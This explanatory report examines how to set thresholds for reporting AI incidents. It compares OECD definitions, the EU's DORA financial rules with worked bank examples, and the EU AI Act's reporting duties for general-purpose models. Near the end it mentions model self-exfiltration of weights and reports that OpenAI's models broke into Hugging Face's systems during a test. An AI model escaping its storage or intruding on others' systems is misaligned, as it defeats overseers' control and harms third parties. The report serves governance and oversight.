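# Thresholds for reporting incidents involving general-purpose AI models

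## What a reporting threshold is for

Incident reporting means telling a public authority or other central body about failures that caused harm or nearly did. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done it for decades. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that extend it to the companies that develop the most capable AI models. No authority can deal with every failure, so a reporting system needs a threshold that separates the events a company must report from those it may handle on its own.

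A reporting threshold is hard to set even for an ordinary case. Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot, and some people ask it about their medicines. Almost all of them get good answers, but every week a small fraction get a confident, wrong answer about whether two drugs are safe together. Most of these people check with a pharmacist or never take the drugs. Some feel ill for a day and blame something they ate. Occasionally someone ends up in hospital, and neither the patient nor the doctor thinks to tell the company. This pattern stays about the same from week to week. Should the company report each hospital visit it hears about, report the whole pattern once, report it again whenever it gets worse, or report nothing because the chatbot is working about as well as it ever has?

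### The chain from provider to user

The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are examples. A model's provider is the company that develops it and makes it available. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service, such as a pharmacy chain with an assistant on its website.

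In the case above, the provider runs the chatbot itself. It probably also sells access to the model, which can put several other companies between the provider and the user. A software firm builds an assistant on the model, a cloud company hosts it, the pharmacy chain adds its own instructions, and a customer types the question. The model can give the same wrong answer through many such assistants, to people who have never heard of the provider.

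People tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll on consumer products in general. People who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. When the public uses a model through a deployer, the model's provider is in the manufacturer's position.

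### Incident, hazard and near miss

Much of the later work on the subject builds on definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be:

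- injury or harm to health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. A serious AI incident is one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda matched this definition to the draft EU AI Act, which uses the legal term "serious incident".

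By these definitions, the chatbot causes AI incidents every week, because a day's illness is harm to health and the OECD set no minimum level of harm. A hospital stay may well count as a serious incident. The wrong answers that a pharmacist catches are near misses. Perset and Aranda also foresaw that small incidents could add up to a serious one, and chose the words "series of events" to allow for that. They did not specify how many small harms that would take, and wrote that each jurisdiction may define seriousness differently.

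The AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and researchers fill largely from press reports, uses a wider definition: "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. Allegations and near misses therefore count as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, add a test for near harm: something outside the system must have prevented the harm. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, that counts as a near-harm event. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually does not count. The database could therefore include the error the pharmacist caught, but would not include a wrong answer that the provider's own filter blocked.

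The database's definition is narrower than the OECD's in one respect, because it requires a specific event, including what happened, to whom, and in what setting. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called the definition "eventy" and explained that submissions that did not fit it had built up in the review queue. They created a second category, the "issue", for these submissions. A patient's case reported in a newspaper would count as an incident. A study showing that the chatbot gets some share of drug questions wrong would be an issue unless it identified actual cases, however many people the errors had hurt. The OECD's definition could cover the whole pattern of errors because it includes the word "circumstance".

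The database's editors have not always been so strict. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did index harms to society at large, and that these entries were perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare. Other archives use different criteria. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found one that listed a case of scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which they considered outside the OECD's definition at the time.

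### Definition, threshold and deadline

A definition determines which events count as incidents. A threshold determines which events a company must report to an authority, and a deadline sets how soon it must report them.

People confuse the definition of an incident with the threshold for reporting it partly because legislators combine the two. In the AI Act, the term "serious incident" serves as both. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that meeting the definition triggers the duty to report, and the kind of harm then sets the deadline, from two to fifteen days. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in finance, separates the two steps. It defines an incident in general terms, then sets materiality thresholds, which are levels on criteria such as the number of clients affected.

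Separating the definition of an incident from the threshold for reporting one avoids some pointless argument. A provider that denies that its wrong answers about drugs are "incidents" often means only that it should not have to report each one. It could be right about that even if the answers are incidents. A public archive can define incidents broadly because an entry in it obliges nobody to do anything. Once a legal duty to report depends on the definition, every broadening of it brings more reports, unless a separate threshold determines which incidents must be reported.

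The deadline has a difficulty of its own. It has to run from some moment, and the chatbot's errors have no obvious first day.

### Regulators, the public and the police

An incident report goes to a regulator or another public body. It is different from public disclosure and from a call to the police about a user.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are both forms of public disclosure. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses language models to identify incidents and hazards in articles from a news service that processes over 150,000 a day. Both collections therefore hold mostly what reached the press, and neither will include harm that a user blamed on something else. A report to a regulator can contain what only the company knows, such as error rates and internal test results, and it need not become public.

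An alert to the police is about a person. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possibly furthering violence, and the company banned the account but did not refer its owner to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian police allege that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. She added that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would have referred the account under the new ones. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for not notifying the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over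 Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026).

OpenAI's rule is now to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has named no target, means or time, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company said it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

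This dispute over a threshold had terrible stakes, but the threshold measured how dangerous a user was, not whether the model had failed. Reports of child exploitation also concern users rather than model failures. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 of them to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. A regulator could read all of these reports and learn nothing about the drug answers. Some events would call for both kinds of report. If a model helped a user to plan an attack, the police would need to know about the user and the regulator about the model, though probably not equally quickly.

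### Four purposes that call for different lines

The right threshold depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes, learning from failures and holding companies to account, and observe that few reporting systems achieve both because the two often require opposite designs. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, also want reports to reveal high-risk systems and emerging risks, which is closer to early warning. Another purpose is to coordinate action among several organisations.

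Suppose the provider releases a new version of its model on Monday, and by Wednesday its logs show the drug error far more often. Nobody is known to have been harmed, and many of the facts are still missing, but the provider should report now to give early warning. A threshold based on injuries would not require a report yet, so the threshold has to depend on how likely the harm is and how fast the error is spreading. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later, so that officials can decide early whether they need to step in.

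If reports are meant to support a coordinated response, the threshold has to depend on who must act. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes a single call and passes reports of ecological damage to the environmental regulator and reports of train accidents to the railway regulator. Little coordination is needed if the provider can correct the wrong drug answers by itself before the weekend, even if many people saw them. Much more is needed if hospitals in several countries have built the faulty model into their own software, even if only one patient has been injured.

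If the purpose of reporting is learning, the threshold should be low, because most of the information comes from events that did no damage. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, which has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator and removes the reporters' identities. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. For learning, the pharmacist's catches are worth collecting, though perhaps only a sample of them. It is far from certain that AI companies would join such a scheme. A version for American railways attracted 23 of about 800 companies, and Wei and Heim expect competition between AI developers to hinder participation too.

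Accountability requires a high threshold that is hard to dispute, such as a death or a serious injury, because a report may lead to a penalty and companies will look for ways to avoid reporting. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, so companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. In the chatbot example, a report for accountability would cover the hospital cases and include a record of what the provider knew about them.

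A reporting threshold can be used to learn from incidents or to decide when to penalise a company. If penalties applied at a threshold low enough for learning, a company could be penalised for thousands of trivial errors. Raising the threshold to a level suitable for penalties would exclude minor incidents that are useful for learning. It is therefore hard to judge a proposed criterion, whether it counts people, days or euros, without knowing which purpose it is meant to serve.

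### Why general-purpose models fit badly

Older reporting rules mostly cover identifiable events, such as a collision, a spill or an outage. The drug answers differ from these events in three ways.

The harm from general-purpose AI models is diffuse. Paeth and colleagues note that when an application has millions of users a month, even a small probability of a false answer can affect thousands of people. They add that some harms may not be observable in any one person, only across the whole group. For example, an upset stomach caused by a bad answer looks like any other upset stomach. Sidhu and colleagues describe counting incidents as an open problem when the harm from one model is spread over many people or many separate deployments.

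The failure is also probabilistic. The same question, asked twice, can get a right answer and then a wrong one. No part has broken, and the model may never have gone from working to not working. Wei and Heim contrast security flaws, which a company can often patch, with unsafe behaviour, which is harder to remove from the model itself. A provider may lower the error rate but never reach zero, so some failures are part of normal operation. These failures also closely resemble one another. The AI Incident Database labels a new incident a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known one, and a mass-market chatbot could produce variants without end.

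Finally, no one party knows enough. The provider can test the model and look for patterns in the traffic it can see, but it cannot tell which users went on to take the pills. The pharmacy chain hears only its own customers' complaints. The patient knows about the illness but may not know that an AI system wrote the advice, let alone whose model it was. Automated monitoring closes only part of the gap. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, and those were faults inside services that engineers were watching. The share is presumably much higher for an illness that begins with plausible written advice about two drugs. If only the provider has a duty to report, the reports will cover only the cases it has some way of finding out about.

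## How EU financial rules classify a major ICT incident

DORA sets numerical thresholds for deciding which incidents must be reported. A bank whose systems fail can check the failure against figures such as 100,000 clients, two hours of downtime and 100,000 euros of losses to work out whether it has to tell its supervisor. These figures only make sense together with the rules for measuring and combining them, and those rules were designed for financial firms. This limits how far the figures can be reused for AI models.

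The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers 20 types of firm, from banks and insurers to stock exchanges and crypto-asset companies. Its text on EUR-Lex defines an incident related to information and communication technology (ICT) as an unplanned event or series of linked events that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. "Security" is meant broadly here, and covers more than cybersecurity. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* puts the share related to cybersecurity at only 10%.

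A firm must record every ICT-related incident but has to report only the major ones. DORA defines a major incident as one with a "high adverse impact" on systems that support critical or important functions, but does not say how high. It lists the criteria and has the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions, draft the thresholds. The authorities worked with the European Central Bank and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and held a public consultation. They stayed close to older reporting rules, such as those for payment services, so that firms already reporting under them would not have to start again. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds, based on their draft.

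### The critical-service condition

A firm first asks whether the incident affected a critical service. There are three ways to answer yes:

- the incident affected systems that support a critical or important function, meaning one whose disruption would materially impair the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law;
- it affected a financial service that needs authorisation or that authorities supervise;
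- somebody maliciously broke into the firm's systems.

This step has no numerical threshold. If a bank's software for booking meeting rooms fails for a week, the bank can end its assessment here, however many staff are affected. Most services that a bank's customers use, such as payments and deposits, need authorisation, so the condition probably excludes failures of internal systems far more often than failures that customers would notice.

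### The six thresholds

If the incident did affect a critical service, the firm compares it with six materiality thresholds.

| Criterion | The incident meets the threshold if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Clients, financial counterparts and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the clients using the service; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved in the service; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterpart that counts as "relevant" |
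| Reputational impact | The media cover it; different clients or counterparts complain repeatedly; the firm will probably be unable to meet regulatory requirements; or it will probably lose clients or counterparts, with a material effect on its business |
| Duration and downtime | It lasts more than 24 hours, or causes more than 2 hours of downtime in ICT services that support critical or important functions |
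| Geographical spread | It has an impact in two or more Member States |
| Data losses | It affects data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements; or it is a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses |
| Economic impact | It costs the firm more than 100,000 euros, or probably will |

Each row counts once. An outage that affects 15% of a bank's clients and 12% of its transactions meets one threshold, because both figures belong to the same criterion.

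The client count includes every client, whether a person or a company, that could not use the service or that the incident harmed in some other way. It also includes any third parties that the firm's contracts name as beneficiaries. A financial counterpart is another party with which the firm has a contractual arrangement. A single client is enough to meet the threshold if it is "relevant", which depends on how much the effect on that client would hamper the firm's business objectives or market efficiency. For example, a pension fund that cannot settle a very large trade might be relevant, but a pensioner who cannot pay the rent would not be.

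The reputational threshold looks very easy to reach. A firm should consider how visible the incident has become, but the rules set no minimum number of articles or complaints, and almost any outage that customers notice will bring repeated complaints from different people.

Duration and downtime are separate measurements. Duration runs from when the incident occurs until the firm resolves it. Downtime starts when a service becomes fully or partly unavailable and ends when the firm has restored the previous level of service. If the outage leaves a backlog, downtime continues until the firm has cleared it. For example, if a payment system is back after an hour but needs two more to send the delayed payments, the downtime is three hours.

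For geographical spread, the firm considers its clients and counterparts in other Member States, its branches and sister companies there, and any market infrastructure or suppliers that might spread the problem. It should weigh how significant the impact is, but the rules again give no figure. DORA mentions incidents that affect "more than two Member States", but the supervisors set a stricter threshold of two in the Regulation.

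A data loss occurs when data becomes inaccessible, its source becomes untrustworthy, someone alters it without authorisation, or it reaches a person or system that should not have it. Unless there was an intrusion, the firm then has to judge whether the loss harmed its business objectives or its compliance. This judgement matters because nearly every outage makes some data temporarily inaccessible.

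The economic threshold applies to the incident's cost to the firm. This cost includes stolen funds for which the firm is liable, replacement equipment, overtime, contractual penalties, compensation to customers, lost revenue, and spending on lawyers and publicity. The firm may not subtract money it recovers later, and it leaves out routine maintenance, insurance premiums and improvements made after the incident. A customer's loss counts only if the firm bears it, for example by paying compensation.

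### Why a percentage and a fixed number

The supervisors needed one set of thresholds for firms of very different sizes. The European Commission explains in the Regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its start) why it paired a percentage of clients with a fixed number. The thresholds should reflect a firm's size without burdening small firms disproportionately. The fixed number is mainly for large firms, where a percentage alone would miss incidents that affect a great many people.

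The two figures are equal for a bank with one million clients, since 10% of that is 100,000. For a smaller bank, the percentage is easier to exceed. A bank with 40,000 clients meets the threshold when an incident affects 4,001 of them, and it could never reach 100,000. Banks with more than one million clients exceed the fixed number first. A bank with 20 million clients meets the threshold at 100,001, or about 0.5% of them. If only the percentage applied, an incident could lock out two million of those clients without meeting the threshold.

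The supervisors set both a percentage and an absolute figure for only some of the criteria. The thresholds for transactions and counterparts are percentages only, and the economic threshold is a fixed sum of €100,000, although DORA had asked for costs "in both absolute and relative terms". That sum could be a serious loss for a small insurance broker, while a large bank might spend it on overtime and lawyers in one bad week. A large firm can therefore reach the economic threshold much more easily, regardless of how the incident affected its customers.

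### How the thresholds combine

Article 8 of the Regulation contains the rule that decides the matter. An incident is major if it affected a critical service and, in addition, either of these is true:

- it was a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses;
- it met at least two of the other thresholds.

The supervisors wanted a combination because the criteria overlap. A long outage tends to affect more clients, cost more and attract more complaints than a short one, so no single figure is very informative on its own. They gave the critical-service condition special status because DORA defines a major incident in terms of systems that support critical functions.

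The rules treat intrusions differently because an intruder may do nothing visible for weeks. If no client loses access or complains, a rule that required two thresholds to be met would leave the break-in unreported until the stolen data turned up. A malicious intrusion also counts as affecting a critical service, so one that might lead to data losses satisfies both parts of the rule by itself.

The intrusion route covers only break-ins that the other part of the data-loss threshold does not already cover. Under a literal reading, a break-in that has already damaged the bank's business would therefore have to meet a second threshold, while one that merely might cause data loss would not. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since according to the recitals, cases of malicious access to systems that support critical functions "should always be considered as major incidents".

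### A bank outage, worked through

A hypothetical bank has 900,000 clients who use its mobile app, all in one country. At 09:00 on a Tuesday, a faulty update locks out everybody with a certain make of phone. The bank withdraws the update, and the app works again at 10:40. In the meantime, the bank rejects payments that clients had scheduled, and they have to enter them again.

Payments need authorisation, so the incident affected a critical service. The bank then goes through the thresholds:

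- **Clients and transactions:** the update locked out 60,000 clients, which is 6.7% of the total and below 100,000. The app rejected 18,000 payments out of a daily average of 300,000, or 6%, and their share of the daily value was about the same. No relevant client was among those locked out. Not met.
- **Reputational impact:** several hundred clients complained. Met.
- **Duration and downtime:** both were 1 hour and 40 minutes. Not met.
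- **Geographical spread:** one country. Not met.
- **Data losses:** some clients could not see their accounts for a while, but nobody altered or leaked anything, and the bank concludes that its business objectives did not suffer. Not met.
- **Economic impact:** overtime, outside engineers, compensation and lost fees came to 40,000 euros. Not met.

The incident met one threshold and needed two, so it is not major. The bank records it and does not have to report it.

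If the app had queued the payments instead of rejecting them, and the bank had sent the last one at 11:20, the downtime would have included the backlog and come to 2 hours and 20 minutes, which is above the two-hour limit. With everything else the same, the incident would have met two thresholds, downtime and complaints, and would have been major.

The result is a little strange, because many clients would probably prefer a late payment to a rejected one. Any numerical threshold will produce pairs of cases like this. In return, the bank can apply the threshold without asking a lawyer what "high adverse impact" means, although its conclusion about data losses still involved some judgement.

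### Incidents that recur

A firm could stay below the thresholds, deliberately or not, by splitting one problem into many small incidents. The Regulation therefore treats recurring incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and would together meet the test in Article 8. Firms must check for such patterns every month. The smallest firms, and some others subject to lighter rules under DORA, are exempt.

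Suppose the bank in the first version of the example, which did not have to report, releases another update three months later. The same flaw in the login software locks out 55,000 different clients for 50 minutes. Neither incident is major on its own, but together they affected 115,000 clients and caused two and a half hours of downtime, and clients complained both times. The bank must now report them as one major incident.

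This example adds up the figures, which seems the natural way to read "collectively". The Regulation contains no formula and leaves open whether a client locked out by both outages counts once or twice. The word "apparent" helps the supervisor, since the firm presumably cannot avoid reporting by leaving its investigation unfinished.

The European Commission justifies the rule on the grounds that several small failures with the same cause can indicate serious weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risk. The rule depends on the duty to record all incidents, because a firm that kept no record of the first outage could not connect it with the second.

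### Estimates and deadlines

A firm often has to classify an incident before it knows how many clients or transactions the incident affected. If it cannot determine these numbers, it must estimate them from comparable periods. For example, a bank that does not know how many people tried to log in on Tuesday morning can base its estimate on how many did so on previous Tuesdays.

The rules have similar fallbacks for duration and cost, so missing information is no reason to delay classification. If the firm does not know when the incident began, it measures the duration from the moment of detection. If it later finds that the incident began earlier, it measures from the first trace in its logs or other data. It may also estimate when the incident will end and what it will cost.

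The deadlines are in a separate text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), and come in stages:

- The initial notification is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident.
- The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. The firm must update it once its regular activities have recovered.
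- The final report is due within one month of the latest intermediate report.

In the second version of the example, the downtime passed two hours at 11:00. If the bank classified the incident as major at 11:30, it would have until 15:30 to send the initial notification. If it sent the notification at 15:00, the intermediate report would be due by 15:00 on Friday.

Firms must give more detail at each stage. The initial notification covers what happened, when and how the firm discovered it, which criteria the incident met and which Member States it affected. The firm can leave when the incident occurred until the intermediate report, and the root cause and full costs until the final one. The European Commission says it kept the initial notification short to avoid burdening a firm that is still dealing with the incident.

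A firm that decides only after 24 hours that an incident is major has four hours from that decision to report it. This is reasonable when an incident grows slowly, but it makes the deadline depend heavily on the firm's own classification. If a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, some firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks and trading venues may do so only for the final report.

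The reports name the firm and go to its supervisor, who passes the details on to the European authorities and, where relevant, to other bodies such as the central bank or national cybersecurity teams. Authorities in other Member States receive them unanonymised. The European Commission says the reports are meant to support supervision and prevent problems from spreading across the financial sector. The system is built mainly for accountability and coordination, which fits its fairly high threshold. Learning is secondary and happens mostly through an anonymised annual overview.

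Parts of this may change. EU governments want to simplify the rules on reporting cyber incidents and agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Threats that have not yet done damage

DORA has a separate test for cyber threats, which may never become incidents. A threat is "significant" only if it meets three conditions. First, it could affect the firm's critical or important functions, or other firms, suppliers or clients. Second, it is highly likely to materialise, at this firm or at another. Third, if it did materialise, it could affect a critical service, meet the threshold for clients and transactions, or have an impact in two or more Member States. A firm may also consider the remaining thresholds where they seem relevant.

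Suppose that criminals are exploiting a flaw in a remote-access program and have already broken into three banks. A fourth bank uses the same program for its payment systems and has not yet installed the fix, but it has had no incident. To judge how likely an attack is, the bank considers its own weak points, what it knows about the attackers' abilities and intentions, and how persistent they have been. The rules set no percentage for "high probability", so the bank has to rely on judgement, unlike when it counts locked-out clients. In this case the threat would almost certainly be significant.

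Even so, the bank does not have to tell its supervisor about the threat, but it may do so if it considers the threat relevant to the financial system, users of the service or clients. It must record the threat and, where applicable, tell clients who might be affected how they can protect themselves. If it notifies the supervisor, it indicates which criteria the threat would have met if it had become an actual incident.

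The rules therefore demand much less of firms when harm is possible than when it has occurred. The exception is a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses, which the firm must report before anyone knows whether data has been lost. Even then, an outsider has already gained access to the firm's systems.

### What the design takes for granted

The thresholds rely on several facts about financial firms that are so ordinary that the Regulation has no need to mention them.

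A bank has a contract with each client, so it can work out both the number affected and the total needed to calculate the 10% threshold. Where it has to estimate the number affected, past periods are a good guide because an outage affects whoever is using the service. For example, last Tuesday's logins are a decent estimate of how many clients are locked out today. Those logins would be of little use if the app had worked for everyone but shown a few clients the wrong balance.

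The measure of downtime also depends on the service having worked properly before the incident, because downtime ends when the bank has restored the level of service "that was provided prior to the incident". Payment systems nearly always meet this condition. If a fault has been present since the first day, there is no earlier level of service to restore, though the bank could still measure the fault's duration from the logs.

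A third assumption is that the firm can detect its own failures. The 24-hour limit starts when the firm becomes aware of the incident, and DORA requires firms to have early-warning indicators and procedures for detecting incidents. When a payment system stops, the bank's engineers often know before its customers do. Data theft can take longer to notice, but even a careful intruder may leave traces in systems the bank controls.

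This assumption also explains why the financial firm has to report an incident even if the fault lies with a cloud company or another supplier. The firm may outsource the reporting but remains responsible for it. In AI terms, DORA places the duty on the deployer. That works because the firm notices when a supplier's service stops, but it would work less well if the service kept running and gave subtly wrong results.

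DORA's thresholds were also designed for harm that comes from interruption or intrusion, where a service stops or somebody accesses or alters data without permission. If a bank's app recommended unsuitable investments to 200,000 clients while every system ran as its engineers intended, the number of clients would be twice the threshold. But it is doubtful that this would count as an ICT-related incident, because nothing would have compromised the security of the bank's systems, and the client threshold applies only to such incidents. Other financial rules may well apply to the advice.

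None of the six thresholds measures how badly an incident hurts any one person. A client who could not buy a coffee and a client who lost a house because the deposit arrived late each add one to the count of affected clients. This simplification is tolerable for most banking outages, because the typical harm is a delay and the bank can often compensate the client. A reporting threshold for failures that can put someone in hospital would need a measure of the severity of harm to individuals, which DORA does not contain.

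## What current AI laws and codes require providers to report

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident starts with the severity of harm to individuals, which DORA leaves out. A single death can qualify, and the definition sets no minimum number of clients, duration or sum of money. California and New York also define reportable events largely by harm, but the main figures in their laws are more than 50 people harmed or more than a billion dollars in damage.

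### Four harms and no numbers

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as a serious incident if it results, directly or indirectly, in at least one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

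The Act's list resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident but is wider in one respect. The OECD requires a serious violation of rights, while the Act counts any breach of a duty that protects rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so on a literal reading, a chatbot revealing one person's phone number could count as a serious incident.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They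 must do all this "without undue delay", but the Article does not specify a number of days, a minimum number of victims, or which information is relevant.

Article 3(49) defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems, while the reporting duty in Article 55 concerns models. A model is a component, while a system is something people can use, such as a chatbot. The European Commission points out this mismatch in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) and refers providers of models to a code of practice and to its guidelines on general-purpose models. The explanatory text in *Recital 115* partly addresses the mismatch by covering serious incidents that result from a model's development as well as its use, so an accident during internal testing can count before any product exists.

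The reporting duty took effect in August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, but enforcement began only in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. If one of these older models contributed to a death in December 2026, its provider could therefore argue that it did not yet have to report the incident.

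### Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote in 2025, provides the details that Article 55 lacks. It lists ten commitments on safety and security, and Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though signing is not conclusive evidence. The European Parliament explains that only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. Companies that do not sign the Code still have the duty in Article 55.

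A signatory must send its first report within:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

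Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Even without proof that the model caused the harm, the company must report if it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", a phrase the Code does not define.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist writes to a chatbot's provider about a patient who spent three nights in hospital after taking two medicines together because the chatbot had wrongly told her it was safe. The letter arrives on 2 March, and the provider finds the conversation in its logs on 5 March. Harm to this one patient is enough to require a report. The report is due by 17 March if the letter was enough to make the provider aware of the model's involvement, or by 20 March if the provider became aware only when it found the conversation.

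The phrase "reasonable likelihood" works less well for harm that shows up only in statistics. Suppose 110 of the chatbot's users go to hospital with drug reactions in one month, and 100 of them would have gone even without the chatbot. For any one patient, the chance that the chatbot caused the reaction is 10 in 110, or about 9%. If "reasonable likelihood" means more likely than not, the provider has to report none of these cases, even though ten of them happened because of the chatbot. If 9% is enough, the provider has to report all 110.

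Samwald and colleagues also made two additions to the Act's wording. The first, a small one, specifies that harm to health can be mental as well as physical, which matters for chatbots because they affect people mostly through conversation.

The other addition, serious cybersecurity breaches, is more contentious. The category includes "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Article 3(49) does not name cybersecurity breaches, and a theft of weights might not cause any of the four harms, at least at first. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so a company could argue that a theft that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident.

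In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had and where these affected the EU. The reports it had received presumably did not answer those questions.

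### What a report contains, and where near misses go

The first report covers when the incident started and ended, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If some of this information is missing, the company still reports and notes what it lacks. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

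An incident counts as "resolved" once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks involved, even if the failure itself continues.

The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses. This is the only place in Commitment 9 where near misses appear. Internally, the provider must also consider them when it identifies risks, and may have to reassess its safety framework because of them. But if a pharmacist catches a thousand wrong answers from a model and no patient suffers serious harm, the provider has no incident to report, so Commitment 9 does not require it to report the near misses.

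Since the deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company could delay them by not looking for incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, about any direct channels for reporting incidents. The duty to keep records begins before an incident occurs, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time the company learns of it.

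The Commission published a form for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the form's fields follow the Code's list, and the Commission repeats the Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm would have expected a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The form gives no threshold for deciding whether to report an incident.

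### How the Commission reads "serious" and "indirectly"

Article 73 of the Act sets a second reporting duty, for providers of high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain safety components of products. Their providers generally report to national authorities. The deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* are 15 days in most cases, ten for a death, and two for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries.

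A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and the Commission says its draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover general-purpose models. But both duties rely on the definition in Article 3(49), so the draft is a good indication of how the Commission might interpret it for models.

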